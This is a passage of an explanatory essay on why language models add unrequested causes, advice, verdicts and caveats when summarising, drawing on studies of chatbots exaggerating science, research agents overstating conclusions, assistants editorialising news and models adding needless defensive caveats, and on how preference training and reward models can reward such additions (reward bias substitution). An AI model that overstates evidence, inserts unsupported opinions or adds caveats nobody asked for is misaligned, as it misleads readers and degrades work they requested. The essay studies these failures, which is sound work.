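Peters and Chin-Yee propose several explanations, none of which they tested. Models may have learned to overgeneralise from their training texts, since scientists often do it too. In Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the researchers add that the people who rate answers during training may prefer ones that sound helpful and widely applicable. Later training may also have damaged skills that a model learned earlier (catastrophic forgetting). They compare the effect of the accuracy prompt to telling people not to think of a pink elephant, which makes them think of one.

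In a follow-up study, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate research conclusions in different wordings. Laypeople rated generic conclusions as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did, and the models rated them higher still. A model that rates generic claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" as especially credible might be more likely to write them. But the models rated single sentences and did not write summaries, so this is a guess.

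In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, the psychologist Matt Grawitch criticises the study's use of abstracts as the baseline. He argues that abstracts are unusually cautious and compressed, while readers expect a summary to explain what the findings mean. Researchers generalise much more freely in their discussion sections. In his view, the study measures departures from the abstract's wording and cannot separate exaggeration from reasonable inference.

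The last point is correct, and it is strengthened by how much tense changes dominate the counts for the older models. The complaint about abstracts is weaker. When the models summarised full articles, which include discussion sections, the odds of a generalised conclusion were still 6.72 times as high as in the articles. Abstracts may also be less cautious than Grawitch assumes. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that a model usually interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion, at least in some fields. The test covered one model and a small set of journals from one publisher. If the pattern holds more widely, a summary could follow an abstract faithfully and still overstate the research.

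### Stronger conclusions in newer models' reports

No one appears to have repeated the full test on models released in 2026. Grawitch tried the three prompts on one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The summaries did not reliably contain the same kinds of generalisation, but he calls the check anecdotal.

Research reports offer better evidence on newer models, although writing one is a different task from summarizing. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) tested seven systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. They extracted the main conclusions from each report and collected evidence for and against each one from the cited documents. An LLM judge then scored each conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more meant it was materially stronger or broader than the evidence.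 On one of their four sets of questions, the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more was 27% for GPT Sol 5.6, 29% for GPT Luna 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research.

These shares may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. They also cover only a report's conclusions, not its plain statements. Still, the ranking differs from the one in 2025, when the Claude models stayed closest to their sources and most GPT models did not. A developer's good record on one kind of summary is therefore a poor predictor of how its newer models will do on another task.

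Singha Roy and colleagues describe a recurring pattern, premature closure, that is close to an unrequested verdict. The systems used phrases such as "definitively proves" and "the best approach" when the evidence was mixed. In one report, a system wrote that a method for training models on separate private datasets "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences between the datasets, but the cited documents showed only that the method could reduce it. Premature closure was worse when the user asked which of two approaches looked more promising, because the question called for a choice and the system dropped qualifications to justify one. In those cases the user had requested a verdict, but the system stated it too strongly.

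The researchers also tried instructing the systems to match each claim to its evidence. The instructions alone lowered the share of overly strong conclusions from 29% to 26% for Luna and from 61% to 44% for Sonnet 5. When the systems also received the full text of the documents they had cited, the shares fell to 12% and 25%. In the original reports, Luna had opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%, so they had often missed the qualifications in the sources. This explanation doesn't apply when a model summarises a document that the user has supplied.

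### Verdicts in answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC have counted how often AI assistants add opinions to answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Their journalists reviewed 2,709 of the answers, partly for *editorialisation*, which means adding words that imply a point of view or value judgement absent from the cited source.

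The journalists found significant editorialisation in 141 of the 2,221 answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, or 6%. The figure was 11% for Gemini and ranged from 2% to 15% across broadcasters. The study was not designed to compare countries, and differences in how strictly the journalists judged may explain part of that range.

Several examples come from answers to the question "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", which is about method. Perplexity described a "politically motivated formula", although neither of the reports it cited from the German broadcaster ZDF used that description. ChatGPT called the methods "simplistic, even flawed" and cited the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Another ChatGPT answer ended with a summary that mentioned "exaggerated figures and a controversial calculation method". That sentence had no source, but nearly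 everything before it came from Radio France, so a reader could easily have mistaken the opinion for the broadcaster's.

Favourable words can be verdicts too. ChatGPT wrote of "positive steps in the fight against climate change", and the Dutch broadcaster NOS objected that some people would consider the same steps inadequate or harmful. Gemini went further and wrote that a "drastic and rapid reduction" of emissions to zero was necessary. It attributed this recommendation to the German news programme *Tagesschau* without linking to any report.

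The 6% figure can't be used as a rate for ordinary summaries, because the assistants were answering questions and finding their own sources rather than summarising a fixed text. Some questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", were direct requests for a judgement. But the count includes only significant cases that readers might attribute to a broadcaster, so it leaves out milder verdicts and those that readers would attribute to the assistant.

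The assistants may have been improving at the time. The BBC had run a similar test on answers from December 2024, and significant editorialisation in its own results fell between the two rounds. The EBU also reports an impression that the later answers contained fewer opinionated conclusions. Better models may not account for all of the change, because the BBC used different versions of the assistants and different questions in the two rounds. The later versions, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old.

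### Caveats that nobody requested

Some newer models do the opposite and weaken conclusions without being asked. After giving the asthma figures, such a model might write, "These numbers alone do not establish that demand for care has increased." The sentence is true, but the source never claimed that demand had increased, and the user asked only for the trend.

*Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often language models add "ungrounded qualifications" when revising scientific papers. These are sentences that restrict or question a claim without support in the material the model received. Twelve models each revised 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that predate ChatGPT, with instructions to make each paragraph hold up under peer review. In paragraphs analysing results, the original text had 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words.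 GPT-4o's revisions also had 0.04, Claude Opus 5.5's had 0.08, GPT-5.5's had 0.47 and GPT-6 Astra's had 1.30. GPT-6 Astra also retracted 7.9% of the original claims and softened another 38%.

The caveats depended on the prompt. When Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish the paragraphs, none of them added ungrounded caveats. When asked for a scientifically accurate paragraph, with no mention of reviewers, GPT-6 Astra added them at about 80% of the level it reached when the prompt mentioned peer review. The prompt that told the model to address a reviewer's likely concerns produced the most caveats. Asking for accuracy made the text more guarded here, whereas in 2025 it had made most models' summaries broader. The models and tasks differ too much to show that the effect has reversed, but asking for accuracy is clearly an unreliable way to keep a model to a plain description.

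In a second task, closer to summarising, the models wrote paragraphs from a sheet of facts about a paper's method and results, without the authors' interpretations. The prompt did not mention review, but GPT-6 Astra still produced 0.98 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words in discussion paragraphs, with at least one in every paragraph. No other model exceeded 0.22. Discussion paragraphs require interpretation, however, so the rate might be lower in a two-sentence description of a trend.

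Many of the changes GPT-6 Astra made to the authors' claims were justified. Two doctoral students compared some of the revised paragraphs with the full papers and agreed that 18 changes were retractions. Both judged 13 of these warranted and only one unnecessary. The added qualifications were less useful. The students checked 60 of them, from three models, and both considered 36 redundant, 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

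Four other doctoral students read GPT-6 Astra's revisions and found the versions that addressed reviewers' concerns harder to read than the polished ones. They also rated the authors as less certain in those versions (3.38 out of 5, compared with 4.35). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the caveats did not noticeably affect what these few readers understood.

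By contrast, when Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications from the revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers' overall scores fell by an average of 0.82 on a scale from 1 to 10. The drop was larger where the researchers had cut more words, so part of it may reflect lost content. Liao and colleagues warn that training models on such scores without checking the qualifications against the evidence could reward caveats that readers do not need.

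## Why training makes additions likely

Liao and colleagues warned that training a model on reviewers' scores could teach it to add needless caveats. It could also teach the model to add causes, recommendations and verdicts, but scores are used only late in training. Before that, the model learns from an enormous collection of existing text in *pretraining* and from example responses in instruction tuning. Researchers have measured parts of this process, but nobody appears to have traced an unrequested cause or recommendation through all of it, so much of the explanation is still conjecture.

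### Habits in pretraining text

Pretraining adjusts a model's internal values so that, given part of a document, the word that actually came next becomes more probable. If reports of a rise in hospital visits usually go on to explain the rise, an explanation becomes a probable continuation. The person who wrote such a report may have had good grounds for the explanation, such as a call from a nearby clinic. The model learns that explanations follow trends, but it can't contact a clinic to check whether the explanation it adds is correct.

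This account is plausible but untested. No known study has counted how often writers report a trend and then add a cause or advice in the text that models learn from. The closest evidence concerns press releases about research, because researchers can compare each release with the paper it announces. Many releases are on the open web, so models have probably trained on them.

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, examined 462 health-related press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. They rated advice on a scale from none to explicit advice to the reader, and causal claims on a scale from "associated with" to "increases". A release counted as exaggerated if it scored higher than the paper it described. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association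 between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study on 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Correlation-to-Causation Exaggeration in Press Releases*, used trained classifiers to cover far more releases, and counted a release as exaggerated only if it stated a cause outright when the paper's conclusion was purely correlational. Carro's group took the 22% it compared with its headlines from this study.

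| Study | Press releases | Stronger causal claim than the paper | New or stronger advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner and colleagues | British universities, 2011 | 33% of 182 | 40% of 213 |
| Bratton and colleagues | British universities, 2014–15 | 27% of 154 | 51% of 74 |
| Yu and colleagues | Health research on EurekAlert, 2008–20 | 22% of 6,244 | Not measured |

The advice figures leave out every case in which the paper, the release and the news coverage all contained no advice. The 85 releases with exaggerated advice in the 2011 sample were 40% of the remaining cases, but only 18% of all 462 releases. The older models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested added a recommendation in just 2.5% of summaries. The two measures differ, since the British count includes advice that was merely more direct than the paper's, but the gap suggests that those models did not simply copy press officers' habits.

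Press officers and journalists told Bratton and colleagues that they sometimes consider it their duty to include advice. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease, for example, many would add a warning not to eat too much of it. When the press release had not gone beyond the paper, 60% of news stories still contained new or stronger advice. A model that learns from such text would learn that advice is a normal part of reporting a health finding.

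How often people add causes also depends on the kind of text. Yu and colleagues found that 25.3% of press releases from universities and 16.7% of those from journal publishers turned a correlation into a cause, and the overall rate fell slightly after 2010. A pretrained model also adapts to its context, and a table headed "Monthly visits" looks more like part of a statistical bulletin than a press release. The human rates therefore show that added causes are common in some kinds of text, but they don't predict how often a model will add one to a description.

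### Fewer hedges in recent abstracts

Newer models also learn from text that older models helped to write. *SciZoom* (Jang, Lee and Choi, 2026) compared the abstracts of 16,754 machine-learning papers from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 with 28,192 from after it. The frequency of hedging words such as "may", "might" and "suggest" fell 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Abstracts averaged 177 words, so this is a drop from about one hedge in every three abstracts to one in every four. The frequency of assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "prove" barely changed.

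Jang and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with language models removing caution. They argue that a change in research norms would also have made assertive words more common. That argument is not decisive, because norms could turn against hedging alone, and the study did not identify which abstracts a model had helped to write. The size of the drop is also hard to explain by language models alone. The paper cites an estimate that they had substantially modified about 22.5% of computer science abstracts by September 2024. If that share applied to the whole later period, the modified abstracts would have needed almost no hedges to cause the drop by themselves. Machine-learning researchers may have used the models more than other computer scientists did, especially in 2025, but something else probably contributed.

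A model trained on these abstracts might learn to write "lowers" where an earlier model would have learned to write "may lower". It would not necessarily learn to add more causes, since dropping a hedge only strengthens an existing claim. The trend may not last. If researchers now revise their papers with models like GPT-6 Astra, which added many caveats in Liao and colleagues' tests, future abstracts could contain more hedges.

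### Example answers in instruction tuning

Like pretraining, instruction tuning adjusts the model word by word, so it makes every part of an example response more probable, including any unrequested parts. If the examples answer "Describe this chart" with a trend and a reason for it, the model learns to include a reason when it describes a chart. *CaTS-Bench* guarded against this by removing unsupported causes from its reference captions.

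Other training data contain explanations that nobody has checked against evidence. *LLATISA* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents about 83,000 examples for teaching a model to interpret series of numbers. The hardest level consists of 3,121 multiple-choice questions about real data, such as electricity use or river flow. GPT-5 wrote each question from a series of numbers and a short note on where they came from. The model being trained has to pick which of four scenarios fits the numbers.

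GPT-5 then checked the questions under a detailed set of rules. The rules on numbers and timing are strict. For example, the checker has to scan every point before approving a claim about a maximum, and a "daily" pattern has to repeat at daily intervals. The rules on interpretation are looser. Under the heading "accept plausible narratives", the checker is not to reject a description just because another interpretation exists. Explanations should fit the data, so "due to sunrise" should coincide with a rise and "industrial growth" with a sustained increase. The checker should still reject a description with a wrong number, even if its explanation is good.

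These checks show that an explanation fits the shape of the data, which is much weaker than showing that it is true. "Due to sunrise" would pass as an explanation for a morning rise in electricity demand, although people getting up for work would explain it equally well. Accepting a cause because its timing fits is close to the post hoc fallacy.

A published example from the dataset concerns the power output of a wind turbine in China. The correct answer links several readings near zero to "turbine shutdowns during low wind conditions", but the series contains only power readings, with no record of wind speed or shutdowns. According to the worked solution, the explanation is plausible and the answer has no errors. The three wrong answers also mention wind as an explanation, but they are rejected for misreading a number or a pattern. A model trained on this question practices telling accurate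 readings of the data from inaccurate ones, but it doesn't practice preferring a plain description to one with an unsupported cause, because all four options include a cause.

People reviewed every question at this level, but they checked the numbers, the logic of the worked solution and the correctness of the answer, and none of these checks requires evidence for a cause.

The effect on ordinary descriptions could still be small. Questions of this kind make up less than 4% of the examples, and they explicitly request an interpretation by asking which scenario fits best. A much larger part of the dataset came from plain descriptions, for which the prompt to GPT-5 requested one sentence on the shape, main phases and key events of a series, with no mention of causes. The researchers tested their model mainly on short answers and multiple-choice questions, so their results don't show whether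 it adds explanations when writing freely.

Tuned models can also stay close to a source. Jang and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, to list the main contributions of most papers in *SciZoom* from their abstracts and introductions. Two annotators checked 223 of these items against the papers. On average, they rated 8.3% as only partly supported and none as unsupported. The task was narrow and the source stated most of what the model needed, which may have made additions less likely.

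### How preference training multiplies a small advantage

Preference training starts from comparisons. People, or another model, look at two responses to the same instruction and choose the better one. Developers often use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives any response a numerical score, the reward. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, write in this form:

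P(A is preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A 1-point lead gives 73%, so the reward model should score the summary with the pollen sentence 1 point higher than the plain one if raters choose it 73% of the time.

Developers then train the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the best possible result of this trade-off:

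π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

In this formula, x is the instruction with its source and y is a possible response. The probability of that response is π_ref before this stage of training and π afterwards. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be rescaled to add up to 100%. β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model move further from π_ref.

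Suppose 20% of a model's summaries of the asthma table include a cause, these summaries get 1 more point of reward than the others, and β is 0.5. The weight of the summaries with a cause becomes 0.20 × e² ≈ 1.48, while the weight of the others stays at 0.80. After rescaling, the share with a cause is 1.48 / (1.48 + 0.80), or about 65%.

The result depends heavily on β, as these variations on the example show.

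| How often raters choose the version with a cause | Reward advantage | β | Share of summaries with a cause (20% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| 73% | 1 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 27% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 65% |
| 52% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 97% |
| 27% | −1 | 0.5 | 3% |

When β is small, a slight preference for explanations among raters is enough to make them the model's normal behaviour. The value of 0.02 comes from Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. Training usually stops before reaching the optimum the formula describes, so the table shows the direction and possible size of the effect rather than a forecast.

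If raters dislike unrequested causes, as in the last row, the same process nearly eliminates them. The formula also multiplies an existing probability, so a response that had zero probability before preference training still has zero afterwards. If preference training makes pollen explanations more likely, pretraining and instruction tuning must have made them possible first.

### What reward models and judges favour

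Unrequested causes earn more reward if raters prefer them, but the evidence on whether they do is indirect. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested whether reward models and LLM judges favoured five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each of 100 questions per feature, a language model rewrote a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, they differed mainly in the chosen feature. Three people also judged each pair.

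The models chose the response with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier response in 60.1%. Across all five features, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. Reward models disagreed with people most often over jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs. The vague responses made many broad claims, such as that exercise "supports health", while the specific ones explained an effect. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because they are harder to prove wrong. The verdict that a hospital department is "under strain" is similarly hard to prove wrong.

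The reward models in the study all learned from the same preference data, and the judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) are now old. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version was marked as worse reduced the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The preferences therefore come partly from the training data, and developers can weaken them by changing that data.

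In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the five LLM judges favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 favoured concise ones. When the shorter answer had lost real content, all five usually chose the longer one. A judge that penalises padding in summaries might therefore still reward an added cause such as "because of pollen", since it appears to complete the answer.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. Four of them picked the correct solution more often when it was the concise one. The gap was largest for a reward model from AllenAI, which was right 81.2% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. The fifth, DeBERTa, did better when the correct solution was verbose. These results may not apply to summaries, because extra words can't improve a right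 answer in mathematics, whereas an explanation can seem to add value to a summary.

None of these studies tested *insight*, which a cause or recommendation might appear to show. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest in the Utrecht University article that raters favour answers that sound helpful and widely applicable, but this is still a hypothesis.

Developers who want shorter answers can penalize length during training, but this may create another problem. Lamparth and colleagues gave a small Llama 3.2 model further preference training with and without such a penalty. Without the penalty, the model's expressed confidence and its accuracy on open trivia questions did not change. With it, answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and was less accurate. The researchers call this reward bias substitution, meaning that when training blocks one way of getting a high score, the model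 learns another.

Their penalty formula also shows why a limit on length might not remove causes. The lower of the two settings they tried deducted 4 points per 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). A separate 25-token sentence about pollen would lower the score by 1 point, which cancels its advantage in the worked example. The phrase "because of pollen" takes about four tokens and would lower the score by only 0.16 points. If the phrase impressed raters as much as the full sentence did, the penalty would favour summaries that state the cause in a few words.

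### Ratings of generic claims

In the study by Peters and colleagues, ChatGPT-5 rated the credibility of generic claims about 1.05 points higher than laypeople did on a five-point scale, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated it 0.69 points higher. These high ratings could matter in preference training too, because language models now do some of the rating.

However, both models rated past-tense and hedged conclusions about equally generously. Their ratings show a general trust in research findings more than a preference for generic wording. Across all the groups in the study, past-tense conclusions received slightly higher credibility ratings than generic ones.

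A question about wording gives stronger evidence, though only for one model. Peters and colleagues asked which of four sentences would best report a statistically significant finding of medium size. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its responses, compared with 6% of the people who stated a preference. Most people chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 often justified its choice by saying that the bare statement was confident and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the bare statement only 4% of the time, so the preference is not common to all models. All four sentences called the treatment effective, so the test offered no option without a verdict.

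### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

Researchers could find out when the additions appear by comparing versions of one model from successive stages of training, which some developers of open models publish. They could give each version the asthma table, collect several hundred outputs and count the causes, recommendations and verdicts. If the pretrained version already gave pollen as a cause in most outputs, later training could not be the main source of the additions. If the count rose sharply after preference training, raters' tastes would be the more likely explanation.

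The pretrained version is harder to test, because it continues text instead of following instructions. The researchers would have to present the table as part of a document, and the kind of document would affect how many additions they count. The model would be more likely to add an explanation to a table under the heading "Press release" than to one in a statistical yearbook. Testing several kinds of document would show how much the behaviour depends on the kind of document.

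In the closest published comparison, by Lamparth and colleagues, preference training without a length penalty left the model's confidence unchanged. They started with a version of Llama that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show what that earlier training did. It also measured confidence, and a model can add a cause without sounding more confident.

Scoring summaries with a reward model would test raters' tastes more directly. Each summary would need three versions, one with only the trend, one that adds the pollen claim, and one that instead adds an accurate figure of the same length. If the version with the pollen claim scored higher than the one with the extra figure, that would show a preference for explanations that length does not account for. People would have to judge the same versions, because a reward model might score explanations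 highly even if its human raters did not prefer them. The paired rewrites of Bharadwaj and colleagues could be adapted with little change, but their five features do not include causes or recommendations. Liao and colleagues' test with AI reviewers was similar, but it covered caveats and did not control for length.

The comparison for instruction tuning could use two versions of LLaTiSA that Ding, Zhang and colleagues trained during its development, one with the scenario questions and one without. They compared how accurately the two versions answered test questions. Asking both for a plain description of the same series, and counting the causes in each description, would show whether training a model to accept plausible explanations also makes it add them unasked. No published study appears to have run this comparison, or either of the other two, for unrequested causes, recommendations or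 verdicts.

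## When an addition helps the reader and when it misleads

Training may reward fuller answers because people find them more useful. Someone who asks for a trend in hospital visits often has a decision to make, and a likely cause or a suggested action could help. The argument for additions is that requests are incomplete, that a cooperative speaker supplies what the listener needs, and that a summary covering only what was requested can leave out something urgent.

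### The case for saying more

Requests are incomplete. "Describe the trend in two sentences" doesn't specify who will read the summary or whether to give counts or percentages. The model has to settle these points to write anything, but the result is still a description, and a user who wanted a cause could have typed "explain". Incompleteness is a stronger reason to add a cause when the user pastes in a table with no instruction.

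The idea of a cooperative speaker comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that listeners assume a speaker is trying to serve the purpose of the conversation. Grice divided this cooperation into four maxims. Quantity means giving as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Quality means not saying what one believes is false or lacks adequate evidence for. Relation means being relevant, and manner includes being clear and brief. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says, "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver hasn't asked a question, but the reply gives the information the driver needs. Similarly, someone who asks about asthma visits may need to know how many staff to schedule.

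The garage example supports the pollen sentence less than it seems to, because the passer-by knows that the garage exists, while the model has no evidence that pollen raised visits at this hospital. The model's explanation therefore breaks the maxim of quality. It misleads partly because readers expect writers to follow that maxim and have grounds for what they state, so they will probably take the pollen claim as a finding rather than a guess.

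A summary can also mislead readers by leaving something out. Suppose a footnote to the table states that the June figure covers only the first three weeks. "Visits fell to 149 in June" would then repeat the number correctly but give the wrong impression, because the same daily rate over the full month would produce about 213 visits, well above May's 171. The model should mention the footnote, which isn't an unrequested addition because it is in the source.

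The decision is harder when the source lacks the urgent fact. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of a record that lists asthma and propranolol, a heart drug that can trigger severe asthma attacks. If the record doesn't mention the danger, a warning is an unrequested addition, but almost any doctor would want it. Unlike the pollen claim, the warning follows from established medical knowledge and two facts in the record. The doctor can check it in a minute, and missing the danger could be fatal.

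This supports telling the doctor, but the model could write the summary as requested and put the warning on a separate line, labeled as the model's own. For the asthma table, it could offer to list possible causes without asserting any of them. Such offers become tiresome if every answer ends with one. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to cut "teaser-style phrasing" such as "If you want…". A separate note also works only if readers treat it differently from the rest of the text, and experiments on labels give some reason to doubt that they do.

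### Developers' rules on reading a request

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* requires a model to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. The model must also "never overstep" by pursuing goals that the instructions neither state nor logically require. In the example given, a model may suggest ways to handle a difficult situation with a peer, but it must not message the peer itself. Because this example is about actions, the rule doesn't clearly exclude unrequested advice about inhalers.

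Other parts of the document apply more directly to summaries. By default, the model must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth, a rule that would cover the footnote about June. Where an objective stance is appropriate, the model should avoid subjective terms unless it is quoting or citing a source, which is a reason to avoid "under strain". OpenAI also lists generating text among an assistant's possible side effects, because it can use up the user's time and money.

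One of the approved examples, however, contains an unrequested causal claim. The user asks for a breakdown of scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, by ethnicity and parental education. The model's response gives the figures, followed by a statement that the gaps have many interacting causes, including socioeconomic background and school quality. OpenAI doesn't explain the addition, but it may be meant to keep readers from supplying a worse explanation themselves. That reason hardly applies to the asthma table, because few readers would draw a harmful conclusion from it.

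OpenAI has revised the document twice since then. The changes it announced don't include these passages, but in August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That could affect a request to summarise "how the new rules cut visits" when the data don't show that the rules did so.

Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), calls for Claude models to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed, so substantive edits would be too liberal. As a summary of the asthma table, "Visits rose and then fell" would be too literal because it leaves out the size and timing of the changes. Adding the pollen, the inhalers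 and the strain would be too liberal.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider the goal behind a request. If it notices other bugs while fixing one in a user's code, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. The equivalent for the asthma table would be to report an apparent typing error without correcting it. The document also discourages unnecessary caveats and, for simple tasks, unnecessary clarifying questions, but Claude should still ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

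Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always follow these documents, so the rules show what developers want but don't guarantee what a user will get. The rules also depend on the model's judgment of what the user wants, and readers disagree about that.

### What readers want from a description

Lundgard and Satyanarayan tested readers' preferences with the four-level model of chart descriptions in *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions*. If the asthma figures were a line chart, the levels would look like this:

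- **Level 1, construction:** "A line chart shows monthly asthma visits from January to June."
- **Level 2, statistics:** "Visits were lowest in February, at 118, and highest in May, at 171."
- **Level 3, patterns:** "Visits climbed through the spring before easing in June."
- **Level 4, context:** "The pollen season drove the rise."

Software can produce the first two levels from the data and the chart's settings alone. Level 3 requires a person, or possibly a machine, to perceive a pattern. Level 4 also requires knowledge from outside the chart. In 2021, Lundgard and Satyanarayan wrote that producing Level 4 content was, for the time being, "a uniquely human endeavor." Language models now write such sentences readily, so the practical question is when they should. The levels classify sentences by subject, not accuracy, so a documented cause and an invented one both belong to Level 4. There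 is no separate level for recommendations.

The researchers asked 30 blind and 90 sighted readers to rank descriptions of 15 charts by usefulness. Each chart had four descriptions, one per level, in random order and without labels. Sighted readers found Levels 3 and 4 the most useful. Blind readers preferred Levels 2 and 3, and ranked Level 4 among the least useful, along with Level 1.

The readers' comments showed the same split. Among blind readers, 63% were emphatic that descriptions should leave out interpretation, context and editorialising. One wanted "time and space to interpret the numbers for myself" before reading any analysis. Only 4% of sighted readers explicitly wanted Level 4 content left out, while 41% said the most useful descriptions told a story, gave an important conclusion or offered deeper insight. One sighted reader wanted the writer to turn the data into a story and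 arrive at a solution, in effect asking for a recommendation.

These preferences don't show that readers want invented causes. People wrote the explanations, and the researchers chose them as good examples of their level. Readers also had to rank something last, so a low position doesn't necessarily mean they objected to the content.

The difference between the groups may come from their access to the chart. Sighted readers could compare an explanation with the data, while blind readers had to imagine coming across a chart that their screen reader couldn't read. The study didn't test this, and the groups also differed in education and in how the researchers recruited them. If access is the reason, someone who reads a summary instead of a long report is in a similar position to the blind readers, because they can't easily tell which sentences come from the report and which the model added.

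### What readers take from causal wording

In August 2026, Isch, Dörr and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* on how often researchers overstate causes and how readers respond. Silicon Canals describes the study in detail. The researchers ran a classifier on 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which are collected at one point in time, without random assignment, and don't show what happened first. Such data generally can't establish a cause, but 46.3% of the articles used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. The rate stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000 and passed 60% by 2024.

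The total is approximate. Checks against expert coders suggested that the classifier missed some causal language, but when two of the researchers reviewed a sample from prestigious journals, only 68% of the articles were strictly cross-sectional. *Narrative License*, a page by the same group, Penn's Computational Social Science Lab, illustrates this kind of overstatement with a survey of 80 students. The evidence supports saying that students who used social media more reported slightly higher anxiety. The overstated version is that social media causes anxiety and explains the rise in mental health disorders among young people.

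For the experiment, the researchers recruited 1,105 US adults with at least a bachelor's degree. Most of them read one of 28 real abstracts in one of four versions. Some saw the original causal wording, and others saw a rewrite that described only an association. A third group saw the original with a note explaining that the study could not establish causality on its own. A fourth group also saw feedback, labelled as coming from an AI, that pointed out the problems of interpretation. (The remaining 218 people answered questions about their beliefs before and after reading.)

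The readers then rated how strongly they agreed that the study provided causal evidence. The note reduced agreement by 0.4 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.56) and the rewrite by 0.3 (0.07 to 0.43), according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*. The researchers describe these effects as medium-sized, but average agreement stayed above the midpoint of the seven-point scale in every group.

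The readers also summarised the study in their own words, and the researchers gave the same material to GPT-4.1. The table shows the share of summaries that a language model classified as containing a causal claim.

| Version of the abstract | Readers' summaries | GPT-4.1's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original with a note on the method | 64.2% | 41.7% |
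| Original with the note and "AI" feedback | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten as an association | 49.6% | 89.8% |

The note made no statistically significant difference to what people wrote, although it had affected their answers to the direct question. This weakens the argument that a model can safely include a guess if it labels it as a guess. A reader might accept that the pollen explanation is speculative and still tell a colleague that pollen caused the rise. Removing the causal wording worked better, but about half of the readers still wrote a causal summary.

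Leaving causes out can still help, even though that remaining half shows that readers sometimes add their own. The rewritten abstracts still named two things that might be connected, such as social media use and anxiety, while a plain description of the asthma table names only the visits. Readers could still think of pollen, but the summary wouldn't have suggested it.

The experiment is also a reason not to exaggerate the harm. When the researchers asked readers whether changing one thing would change the other, none of the three alternative versions led to significantly different answers from the original. People who had read an abstract held nearly the same beliefs as people who hadn't read one yet. Causal wording therefore affected what readers wrote about a study more than what they believed about the world. A manager who passes on a summary could still spread the causal claim to people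 who know less about it.

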